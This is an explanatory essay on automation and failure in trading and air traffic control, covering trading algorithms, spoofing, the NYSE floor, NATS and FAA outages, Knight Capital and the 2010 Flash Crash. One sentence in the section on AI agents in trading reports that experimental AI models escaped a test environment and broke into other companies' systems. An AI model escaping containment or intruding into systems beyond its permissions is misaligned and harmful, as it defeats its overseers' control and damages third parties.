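Speed is not the only advantage in algorithmic trading, and the queue of orders on a screen can be less equal than it appears. Orders pass through a computer called a gateway on their way to the matching engine, and a firm that shares a gateway with a very busy rival may suffer delays. A former high-frequency trader told MacKenzie that it helped to know whom to call at the exchange. Some American order types also let certain firms reach the front of the queue in ways that others cannot. In currency trading, big banks have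 persuaded some venues to give their algorithms a "last look", a pause of up to a second in which they can refuse a trade.

### Three kinds of trading algorithm

An execution algorithm usually carries out a decision that a person has already made. If a pension fund wants to buy a million shares, a single order of that size would use up the available sell orders and push up the price. The algorithm splits the order into pieces as small as 100 shares and spreads them over hours or days. It responds mainly to trading volume and to how much of the order remains. A common version aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the total money spent on the stock during the day divided by the number of shares traded. If a tenth of the day's trading usually happens in the first half-hour, the algorithm buys about a tenth of the fund's shares then.

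This slicing is visible in London Stock Exchange data. Between 1998 and 2007, the average trade on the exchange's order book shrank from about £58,500 to £14,900, according to figures that Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues reproduce. The number of trades rose 37-fold, partly because the order book was still new in 1998.

A market-making algorithm keeps both a bid and an offer in the book to earn the spread. For example, a firm that bought 100 shares at $20.00 and sold them at $20.01 would make $1. If the price fell to $19.90 before the firm could sell, it would lose $10, as much as it would make on ten such trades. The algorithm therefore monitors the balance of bids and offers and the prices of related investments, such as futures on a share index, for signs that the price is about to move.

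An arbitrage algorithm compares prices across exchanges or between related investments, looking for ones that have drifted apart. If one exchange offers a share at $20.00 while a buyer on another bids $20.02, the algorithm buys on the first and sells on the second, making two cents a share before fees. The strategy depends little on whether the share itself is cheap or expensive. The trades also help coordinate the two prices by pulling them back together.

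Of the tasks that passed to machines, market making changed the most. The specialist had to keep trading even when he would have preferred to stop. Beunza and Millo point out that high-frequency firms took over much of his stabilising role without that duty. These firms can leave the market whenever the risk looks too high, which is also when other traders most need them. Some exchanges still appoint market makers who must quote prices, but their obligations on the New York floor are lighter than they were.

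### How algorithms react to one another

Most trading algorithms never communicate directly. Each one reads the order book and changes it by adding or cancelling orders, and other algorithms respond. MacKenzie calls the sum of these effects an "interaction order", a term he borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it for face-to-face encounters. To study it, he conducted 185 interviews, mostly in Chicago and New York, with traders, programmers, exchange staff, regulators and others. He also visited a data centre and read technical and legal documents.

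His account of spoofing, the placing of orders that a trader means to cancel, shows how these reactions work. Many algorithms predict price changes by comparing the bids with the offers and giving less weight to those further from the best price. MacKenzie suggests weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the first three levels as an illustration. With those weights, the original book above is balanced, at 275 on each side:

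100 × 1 + 200 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.25 = 275

Then a spoofer adds an offer to sell 2,000 shares at $20.03. The selling side rises to 775, and algorithms that expect the price to fall begin to sell. The spoofer buys shares at the lower price, cancels the large offer before anyone can accept it, and sells once the price recovers.

Programmers respond by making their algorithms harder to fool. One of MacKenzie's interviewees had set his firm's algorithms to give a single large order less weight than several small ones with the same total size. Another noticed a rival repeatedly increasing the size of an order, which on that exchange sent it to the back of the queue. An honest trader has little reason to give up a place in the queue, so the firm suspected that the rival never meant the order to be filled. Nobody had officially ruled on that accusation when MacKenzie wrote.

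The law also affects how trading algorithms behave. The United States began its first criminal prosecution for spoofing in October 2014, and a trader told MacKenzie that his firm detected much less of it within three weeks. Traders on the old floor could refuse to deal with a colleague who broke the rules, but anonymous markets rely more on surveillance staff and prosecutors to catch cheats.

MacKenzie concludes that a single algorithm may be the delegate of the people who use it, but that the collection of interacting algorithms is "not our individual or collective delegate". No firm chose the combined result or can change it by correcting its own program. His conclusion about who has control is sound, but his evidence on what the algorithms do is weaker because he relied on what their makers told him. One of them warned that people could honestly misunderstand their own algorithms. MacKenzie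 could not check their accounts because the order data available to academics rarely identifies the firm behind each order.

### An exchange that kept its people

The New York Stock Exchange tried to automate without closing its floor. To study this, Beunza and Millo made 29 visits between 2008 and 2010, interviewed 19 of the Exchange's officials and returned for further interviews until 2013. They also spoke to rivals, academics and former regulators.

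The first design, called Hybrid, ran manual auctions and automatic matching side by side. It worked badly. By the time a specialist found a buyer for an order, an algorithm had often taken it already. The Exchange's computers were also slow. They took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while competitors took about ten. The share of trading that involved people on the floor fell from 19 per cent in 2006 to 11 per cent in early 2007. The Exchange's overall market share fell from 71 per cent in 2006 to 29 per cent in 2008, though Regulation NMS had also made it easier for rivals to compete.

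The second design, introduced in November 2008, separated people and machines by time. Computers matched orders during normal trading. Specialists, renamed designated market makers, ran manual auctions at the opening and close, and whenever a price moved past a set limit. For the rest of the day they traded through their own algorithms and gave up their early view of incoming orders. The floor's share of trading recovered to 22 per cent in 2009, and the Exchange's market share settled at around 27 per cent before slipping again in 2012.

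Beunza and Millo call this "blended automation" and compare it to an aircraft that flies mostly on autopilot but still carries pilots. The exchange keeps both manual and automatic trading, and uses manual trading only in exceptional periods. The daily auctions also give people practice in the work they must do in a crisis.

The design faced a severe test in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled trades made at absurd prices. An early official count lists 12,306 cancelled trades on NASDAQ, 4,903 on Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner as the New York floor, and none on the floor itself, even though it handled about a quarter of trading in the worst half-hour. Procter & Gamble shares fell to $56 on the floor and to $39 elsewhere. A floor trader recalled market makers reminding themselves that the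 prices on other exchanges were "not real".

This is good evidence that the arrangement protected the floor's own prices, but weaker evidence that human judgement did so. The comparison with Arca rules out the owner's reputation as an explanation, but the floor had both people and a rule that stopped automatic matching when prices moved too far. Beunza and Millo report that the rule took effect more than 70,000 times that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day. That is an average of about three times a second over six and a half hours. The people on the floor could have thought carefully about only a small fraction of these stops, so much of the protection may have come from the delay itself.

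The result also doesn't show that the market as a whole became more resilient. When trading slowed on the floor, some orders could go to faster exchanges, where they may have pushed prices down further. Part of the case rests on statements by the Exchange's lawyer and officials, who had an interest in defending the floor. Beunza and Millo themselves doubt that short daily auctions can train a new generation of specialists.

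### Lower costs and better records

Defenders of automation point first to narrower spreads. Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues, who are critical of fully automated exchanges, accept that spreads in share trading have narrowed notably and that small investors now have direct access to the market. Beunza and Millo cite 2011 research by the economists Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that automation lowered trading costs as measured by the spread. Other changes also helped. In 2001, American exchanges cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent, which made narrower spreads possible whether people or machines were trading.

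The spread is a good measure of cost for someone buying 100 shares, but a worse one for a pension fund, which places much larger orders. In the worked example, the spread was one cent, yet the buyer of 300 shares paid about two-thirds of a cent more per share than the best offer. A much larger order would have cost even more per share. A narrow spread on a calm day is also a poor guide to what will remain in the order book when market makers withdraw. Automation has probably made ordinary trading cheaper for most investors, but we can't tell from the evidence on spreads whether it helped as much with large orders or in a crisis.

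The other main benefit is better records. In 1963, American regulators complained that dealers connected only by telephone were too hard to supervise. An electronic market records every order, including cancelled ones, and Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues agree that this has made surveillance more effective. But records are not always enough to explain events. According to MacKenzie, five American authorities spent months studying 12 minutes of violent price movements in government bonds in October 2014 and could not fully establish what had caused them.

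### How far AI agents trade now

The algorithms described so far follow fairly narrow instructions, and the fastest ones are often simple. An AI agent can take a goal in ordinary language and work out many of the steps itself. Reports from late 2026 differ on how much trading such agents do, partly because they count different things.

The most optimistic reports come from banks. In July 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described large American banks giving AI agents real jobs, including in trading. By November, according to Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け*, all large American banks were using agents somewhere in their business, and trading was among the areas covered. But many were tightening limits on them after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

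A bank can use an AI agent in trading without letting it negotiate or make trades. The clearest public example of agents negotiating a trade is a deal between Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft, which The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes as a proof of concept. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent what terms would be acceptable. The agent then negotiated the price of a US Treasury bill with BNY's agent, and people approved the result. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* reports that BNY's system keeps a record of the messages, control checks and human decisions. BNY's head of markets, Laide Majiyagbe, sees a role for such agents between fully electronic trading and deals that human brokers negotiate.

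Human traders are more doubtful. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), they said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for some time. They have an obvious interest in believing this, just as BNY has an interest in promoting its system. Company finance chiefs, the potential customers for agents like Microsoft's, are divided. PYMNTS found that 32 per cent were highly interested in using agents to manage their company's cash and investments, while 47 per cent would give agents no access at all. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that humans still oversee AI-driven execution at Acadian, an investment manager.

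Private investors can already delegate more than these institutions. In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI assistants, and it later introduced its own agents. Hammer (2026), in *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*, reports that 150,000 investors had used the outside connection, about 0.5 per cent of Robinhood's 28 million customers. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can switch this off and let the agent trade alone. The agent can use only money in a separate account. Robinhood says it does not control or monitor the agents, and customers bear all the risk. Large banks block outside agents from trading in customers' accounts, according to Reuters.

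Some people can build their own trading systems instead of using a broker's product. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He argues that regulators may miss thousands of similar systems because they mainly survey banks. The commentary cites reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one such market, are bots. A bot may be a simple program, so this figure does not show how many are AI agents.

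According to the same commentary, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that the financial system's use of agentic AI did not yet threaten its stability, but expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. The November reports fit that judgement for large institutions, whose agents mostly assist people or act within limits that people set. The agents that trade without approval belong mainly to private investors, and nobody has a reliable count of them.

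### Who coordinates the market

Nobody is responsible for a whole market in the way that an air traffic control company is responsible for every aircraft in its part of the sky. An exchange can pause trading on its own system, and a firm can stop its own algorithms. Regulators write rules and investigate afterwards, but do not direct trades.

This was partly a choice. In the 1970s, as MacKenzie recounts, prominent economists backed a single electronic order book for all American share trading. The exchanges saw it as a threat and won support for a network linking their separate markets instead. Even a single book would only have matched orders, without making anyone responsible for ensuring there were enough buyers. The specialist came closest to having that duty, but only for one share on one exchange.

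| Coordinating role | New York floor in 2003 | Automated share market | Jobs that automation created or enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Investors, for their own trades; exchange and regulator, for orderly trading | Investors and trading firms, for their own trades; exchanges and regulator, for market rules | Algorithm designer, who turns a firm's aims into instructions |
| Observing | Specialist and brokers, by sight and conversation | Machine: exchange data feeds and each firm's copy of the order book | Market-data engineer |
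| Deciding | Specialist, on price; brokers, on when to trade | Machine: trading algorithms, within limits set by each firm | Quantitative researcher; programmer |
| Acting | Specialist and clerk | Machine: matching engine | Exchange systems engineer; data-centre technician |
| Monitoring | Floor officials and fellow brokers | Each firm, for its own algorithms; exchanges and regulator, for trading on their markets | Algorithm risk manager; electronic surveillance analyst |
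| Handling exceptions | Specialist and floor officials | Machine: automatic pauses; exchange staff: cancelled trades; each firm: its own faults | Exchange support staff; trading-systems engineer |

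## Faults inside one system and the return to manual work

Air traffic controllers and trading firms now depend so heavily on automated systems that a breakdown in one can disrupt flights across a whole country or bring down a firm. When an air traffic system breaks down, controllers usually do its work manually and handle fewer aircraft. A faulty trading program may keep buying and selling until someone works out how to stop it.

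### Faults, failures and backups

A fault is a defect, such as a missing line of code or a damaged cable. A failure happens when a system stops doing its job or does it wrongly. A fault can sit in a program for years before an unusual input triggers a failure, so a system with a long record of running smoothly may still have faults.

Designers often give a system a fail-safe state, which it enters when it detects an error and which they expect to do the least harm. Flashing lights at a junction with a signal fault are one example. People then need a fallback, a reduced and often manual way of working while the system is out of action. At the junction, drivers take turns or a police officer directs them.

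Many systems also have a backup machine that takes over when the first one stops. Suppose each machine is out of service for one hour in every 1,000. If their breakdowns are unrelated, both will be out at once for one hour in a million. That reasoning works for a power cut in one equipment room, but not for a software fault if both machines run the same program, because an input that stops one will stop the other. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

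### The flight plan that stopped two computers

Britain's air traffic control system had a common-mode failure on 28 August 2023. It began in a program that prepares flight plans for NATS's flight data system. The program receives each plan from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, and extracts the part of the route that crosses British airspace. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by an independent panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs what went wrong.

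The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its route included DVL, the code for a waypoint (a named navigation point) at Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol's computers added further waypoints, as they normally do, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL. The program then went through these steps:

1. It found the point where the flight would enter British airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point and rejected the first two candidates, because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
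3. It reached Deauville, found the code DVL in the original plan and accepted it. But the DVL in the original plan was in North Dakota.
4. The flight now appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived. The program treated this as a critical error, disconnected from the flight data system and went into maintenance mode, its fail-safe state.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way.

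All this took about 20 seconds. The two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to guard against hardware failures. NATS uses different software in the primary and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely.

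The flight data system already held about four hours of processed plans, so controllers did not lose their information at once, but those plans went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff at Swanwick, the control centre in southern England, could type in about 60 plans an hour using seven terminals, while the software processed 700 to 800 in a busy hour. They mostly updated plans for flights already in the air, and NATS limited how many more flights could enter British airspace.

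| Time | Limit on flights in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 an hour |
| 12:20 | 60 an hour |
| 13:00 | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | NATS starts to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limits |

Meanwhile, engineers kept restarting the program, but it stopped each time. The message system that supplied its flight plans kept the problem plan at the front of the queue until the program confirmed that it had finished with it. The program could not finish, so it received the same plan every time it reconnected. NATS did not call Frequentis Comsoft until more than four hours after the failure began. Frequentis Comsoft's engineers realised that somebody had to move the plan out of the queue, and by their estimate they found this solution within 30 minutes of the call.

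The CAA panel blamed this delay partly on staffing and procedure. It was a public holiday, and the on-call engineer who knew the system best was at home. The engineer tried to fix it remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach the site. The team followed its usual steps for seeking more expert help, and no single manager was in charge of the whole incident.

Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but the CAA estimated that it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. Investigators disagreed about whether the software should have stopped. According to Computer Weekly, NATS's investigation found that the primary system had acted as programmed and had not failed. NATS argued that stopping was the safest choice because the program could not determine whether one plan or many were wrong. That is a reasonable defence of the system's first response to the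 error, but a weaker one of giving the backup the same plan that had stopped the primary. The panel thought the system should have been designed to set such data aside, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the backup should not have received it.

The fault was also more avoidable than NATS and the manufacturer suggested. They said that nobody could reasonably have found it in testing, because the combination of circumstances was unique and the program had handled more than 15 million plans without encountering it. But NATS's design document required software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, and the manufacturer missed the necessary logic when writing the code. BTW Media reports that a 2021 rewrite left out a separate protection, and that more than 400,000 test plans failed to reproduce the problem. A single test written for the duplicate-name requirement might have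 been more useful than thousands of ordinary plans.

The panel also asked whether more people could have kept traffic moving. NATS calculated that replacing 80 per cent of the program's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff prevented all of it, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also warned that so much typing would introduce more errors. The panel accepted that a full manual replacement was not worthwhile, but recommended having skilled engineers on site when traffic was heavy.

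### Two requests within a millisecond

On 8 September 2026, the flight data system itself failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* summarises an account by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major computer incidents. A routine request for an aircraft's identification code and a higher-priority system message collided within about a millisecond. The collision exposed an old software defect that corrupted some of the flight data.

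A "race condition" is a fault that depends on the exact timing of two operations. Typically, one task is halfway through changing a record when a more urgent task changes the same record, and the result mixes the two. Such faults are hard to find by testing. *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026) describes a window of exposure of about one millisecond. Suppose, for illustration, that the urgent message arrived at a random moment once an hour. Only one request in 3.6 million would then fall within the same millisecond. A tester who made 100,000 requests would have less than a 3 per cent chance of seeing the fault, but in a system handling 8,000 requests a day it would occur about once every 15 months.

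Corrupted data first appeared at 10:00, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre. At 12:45, all departures from UK airports stopped. The Cyber Monitoring Centre says an automatic link between systems was then lost at 13:32. But NATS's chief executive had told government officials at 13:25 that a major incident was under way at the London Area Control centre, so the exact order of events remains uncertain.

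The lost link connected London Area Control to the flight data system. According to NATS, the link dropped by design when the data contained a serious error, so that the problem would not spread. Controllers lost some live flight data but could still see every aircraft on radar and speak to its crew. They arranged handovers with neighbouring centres themselves, and NATS cut the number of aircraft allowed into each sector.

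Airports also began to run out of room, because aircraft kept arriving while few could leave. NATS then had to divert some inbound flights, even though the original problem was with data rather than runways.

Engineers restored the system within three and a half hours, but restrictions lasted until the evening. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, about a quarter fewer than the roughly 8,000 forecast. It found no evidence of a cyberattack or controller error. By 16 September, its supplier had delivered a permanent software fix, which NATS was testing before use. NATS also promised a full report within 60 days. The regulator ordered an independent review, which also covers another disruption on 21 September. According to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026* (2026), the review will produce its first findings by the end of January 2027 and a final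 report by 8 March.

NATS stressed that this failure was unrelated to the one in 2023. The faults were in different programs, but a single modernisation project is meant to replace both. In 2024 the CAA panel said the project's completion date had slipped from the 2000s to 2015 and then to 2030. It warned that the people who understood the old systems would have retired by then. It also thought that an incomplete understanding of this ageing equipment had probably contributed to the 2023 failure.

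The CAA had also just finished checking NATS's response to the panel. In June 2026, it closed the recommendation that NATS keep as much airspace capacity as possible during a major disruption, saying that NATS had fully met its intent (CAA, 2026). Three months later, NATS again had to cut capacity sharply. The CAA may still have been right, because some reduction was unavoidable once handovers became manual. But a closed recommendation is little evidence of how many flights a fallback can handle during a disruption.

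Communication still seems to have been slow. In 2023, many airlines and airports had waited more than three hours for a chance to question NATS directly, and the panel had called for earlier warnings to them. In 2026, the first call where they could question NATS began at 13:40, almost an hour after departures had stopped.

Controllers could keep aircraft apart on 8 September because they still had radar and radio. Greek controllers had less to fall back on in January 2026, when a radio failure disrupted flights for several hours across the airspace managed from Athens.

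### A router in Arkansas

On 13 November 2026, a fault in America's air traffic communications network disrupted radio and radar. The network carries data to controllers from distant radar and radio sites. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) owns it, and a contractor, L3Harris, operates it. L3Harris was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of replacing old equipment. The router lets older parts of the network exchange data with newer ones.

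Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports the account that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. Technicians tried and failed to install a router on 21 October. On 13 November, a technician returned without knowing that the site's main fibre-optic line had a defect. The technician carried on despite trouble with the settings, and the installation sent a flood of traffic through a backup copper line. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made its older equipment unstable.

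The data that controllers need to talk to pilots and follow aircraft became unreliable at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time. Controllers and crews landed them safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked.

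L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which the FAA had also identified as a possible source. Technicians then turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. The FAA let flights resume at 8:15 p.m. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) describes the ground stop as the country's longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Counts of cancellations on the day of the ground stop range from 9,132 to 12,462, and neither figure separates out those it caused.

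Bedford called it "a bad installation" but said it had also exposed an unknown weakness in the network's design. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Responsibility depends on the cause, but both explanations could be partly true. WPXI reports that 68 devices of the same model were already working, so an incompatibility may have caused trouble only in the conditions at El Dorado.

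Neither explanation accounts for how trouble at one remote site could affect 17 control centres. The London system had automatically cut itself off from the corrupted data, but in America people had to find the likely sources of the excessive traffic and block them. The backup line made matters worse by giving that traffic another way into the network.

A backup can also fail because nobody has made sure that it works. After an outage of about five hours at the two main Dallas airports in September 2025, the FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure that the backup arrangements worked properly, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. American Airlines' chief operating officer said the FAA had told the airline that cuts to two fibre-optic cables had affected both the main data path and its backup.

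### Why delays outlast the repair

Repairing a system does not immediately clear the queue that built up while it was out of action. Suppose 60 flights an hour want to use a piece of airspace, and controllers can normally handle 65. A system then fails for three and a half hours, and manual work reduces capacity to 40 flights an hour. The backlog grows by 20 flights an hour:

(60 − 40) × 3.5 = 70 flights

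Once the system works again, controllers have room for only five extra flights an hour, because new ones keep arriving:

70 / 5 = 14 hours

A failure of three and a half hours therefore causes delays for seventeen and a half hours. The queue contains 35 flights on average over that period, so the flights wait about 612 hours in total, four-fifths of them after the repair.

In the same calculation, halving the repair time would halve the backlog and cut the recovery to seven hours. Raising manual capacity from 40 to 50 flights an hour would have the same effect. Having ten spare places an hour afterwards, instead of five, would also cut the recovery to seven hours. A busy airport may have little control over its spare capacity, so fast repairs and a good fallback are more valuable there.

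Airlines can clear the queue sooner by cancelling 70 flights, but the passengers then need seats on other flights. Quiet hours at night also help clear it. Recovery is slower than the example suggests because, as the CAA panel explained, aircraft and crews end up at the wrong airports and some crews reach the limit on their working hours. Airlines criticised NATS in 2023 for ending its regular calls as soon as it lifted the restrictions, when they still faced days of disruption. NATS did better in 2026, when it held 15 calls over four days.

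### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

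The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders without limit.

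In July 2012, Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians began installing the code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

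The first signs of trouble were emails that another Knight system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, which named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before trading began at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, totalling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

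Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening. The positions appeared in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these positions came from.

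The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to an earlier version is a common remedy when new software causes trouble, but here the earlier version contained the fault, so those seven servers began activating Power Peg as well.

In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. As a result, some other investors traded at worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some at better ones.

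The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, as could a procedure for monitoring the emails. It also found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings, so no court tested them. The emails may have been less obvious in a busy inbox than they are in hindsight. A second check would not have depended on anyone recognising an unusual message, so the case for it is stronger.

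Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to make real offers in the market. The firm corrected that system but did not check broadly whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

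### Stopping and carrying on

In both British air traffic failures, the software detected an error and disconnected automatically, which was safer than letting controllers rely on its data. Controllers could then reduce traffic by holding departing aircraft at the gate. Aircraft already in the air cannot wait indefinitely, so a safe slowdown still requires enough working radio and radar to land them.

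Knight's router had no comparable check. Each order it sent looked normal to an exchange, even though the total made no sense. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to the router. According to the SEC, Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have revealed the problem almost immediately.

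Stopping an automated system causes disruption in both fields. Knight's router normally carried about 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares, so switching it off would have interrupted far more than the 212 faulty orders. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the September 2026 failure in Britain affected about 450,000 passengers. Yet the air traffic systems had an automatic stop and the router did not. One likely reason is that designers of air traffic systems think first about preventing collisions, while a trading firm's most immediate worry is often missing a trade.

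A trading firm also can't recover just by restarting the program. After Knight stopped the orders, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, on which it lost the $460 million. The best time to stop was therefore before the first bad order reached an exchange. In one of its trading groups, Knight used automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies when losses passed a set limit, but it had not added one to the router.

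## Failures between systems that each work as designed

Investigators could trace Knight Capital's loss to one old function on one server. In some other trading and aviation failures, each system works as designed, and the harm comes from how the systems interact.

### A failure without a fault

Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 21 degrees and an air conditioner that runs above 20. Between those temperatures both machines run and counteract each other, wasting energy. A technician who tested either one alone would find nothing to repair. The waste stops only if somebody changes a setting or connects the two controls.

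This is an interaction failure, which appears only when the parts run together. The owner of a part can look for a fault in it by testing that part, but in an interaction failure each part may have a different owner who can truthfully say that it worked.

It can be hard to tell whether a system worked as designed or had a fault. In the British air traffic failure of 2023, both computers stopped as programmed, but their software lacked logic that the design document required, so they had a fault. A program that correctly follows an unwise instruction is harder to classify. The instruction may do no harm for years, until other programs respond to it in a way the user did not expect.

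### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after studying the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever their operators do, often without anyone making a mistake. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

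Perrow looked for two conditions, complex interaction and tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Its opposite is linear interaction, as on an assembly line, where everyone knows which station will run short if another stops. Tight coupling means that one part's output goes straight into the next, with so little slack that people have no time to step in.

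Either condition alone is less dangerous. A university has many unexpected interactions, but its staff usually have weeks to sort them out. A dam can fail quickly, but engineers understand fairly well how that would happen. When both conditions are present, a disturbance spreads before operators can understand it.

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, found both conditions in automated markets. A vast number of firms with different aims traded on the United States' 13 national stock exchanges and more than 40 other venues, so nobody can foresee every way their programs' reactions might combine. Coupling is tight because the fastest algorithms respond to the order book within millionths of a second, and arbitrage algorithms carry a price change from the futures exchange near Chicago to the share exchanges' computers in New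 Jersey within milliseconds.

They also found a gap in Perrow's theory, which mostly treats a system's surroundings as a source of natural hazards such as bad weather. A trading firm's surroundings consist largely of other firms' programs, which watch the market and react to what it does. The closest case in Perrow's book is a pair of military early-warning systems, each monitoring the other side for signs of an attack.

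Min and Borch, with several colleagues, conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, and the two also did fieldwork at one trading firm. Interviews and fieldwork can show how firms build and supervise their systems, but not how often tight coupling leads to a crash. For the frequency of crashes, they cite two statistical studies suggesting that American markets have about 14 small flash crashes on an average trading day. Most of these go largely unnoticed, so we can infer little from the figure about the chance of a large one.

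### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known large crash happened on 6 May 2010. The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, wrote the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal to be settled later. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day.

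Investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm whose sales target was 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. The company set no limit on price or on how quickly the algorithm could finish.

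Tying sales to volume is common and usually sensible. Heavy trading tends to mean that there are plenty of buyers, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price far. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the same company had once sold a similar number of contracts over more than five hours, taking account of price and time as well as volume.

The first buyers included fast traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the selling pressure into the share market. The fast traders wanted to hold only small positions, so they soon began to sell. In 14 seconds shortly before the futures price reached its low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, often with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This repeated trading of the same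 contracts raised the volume, and the selling algorithm responded to higher volume by selling faster.

Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, later testified that the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts by several traders. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points.

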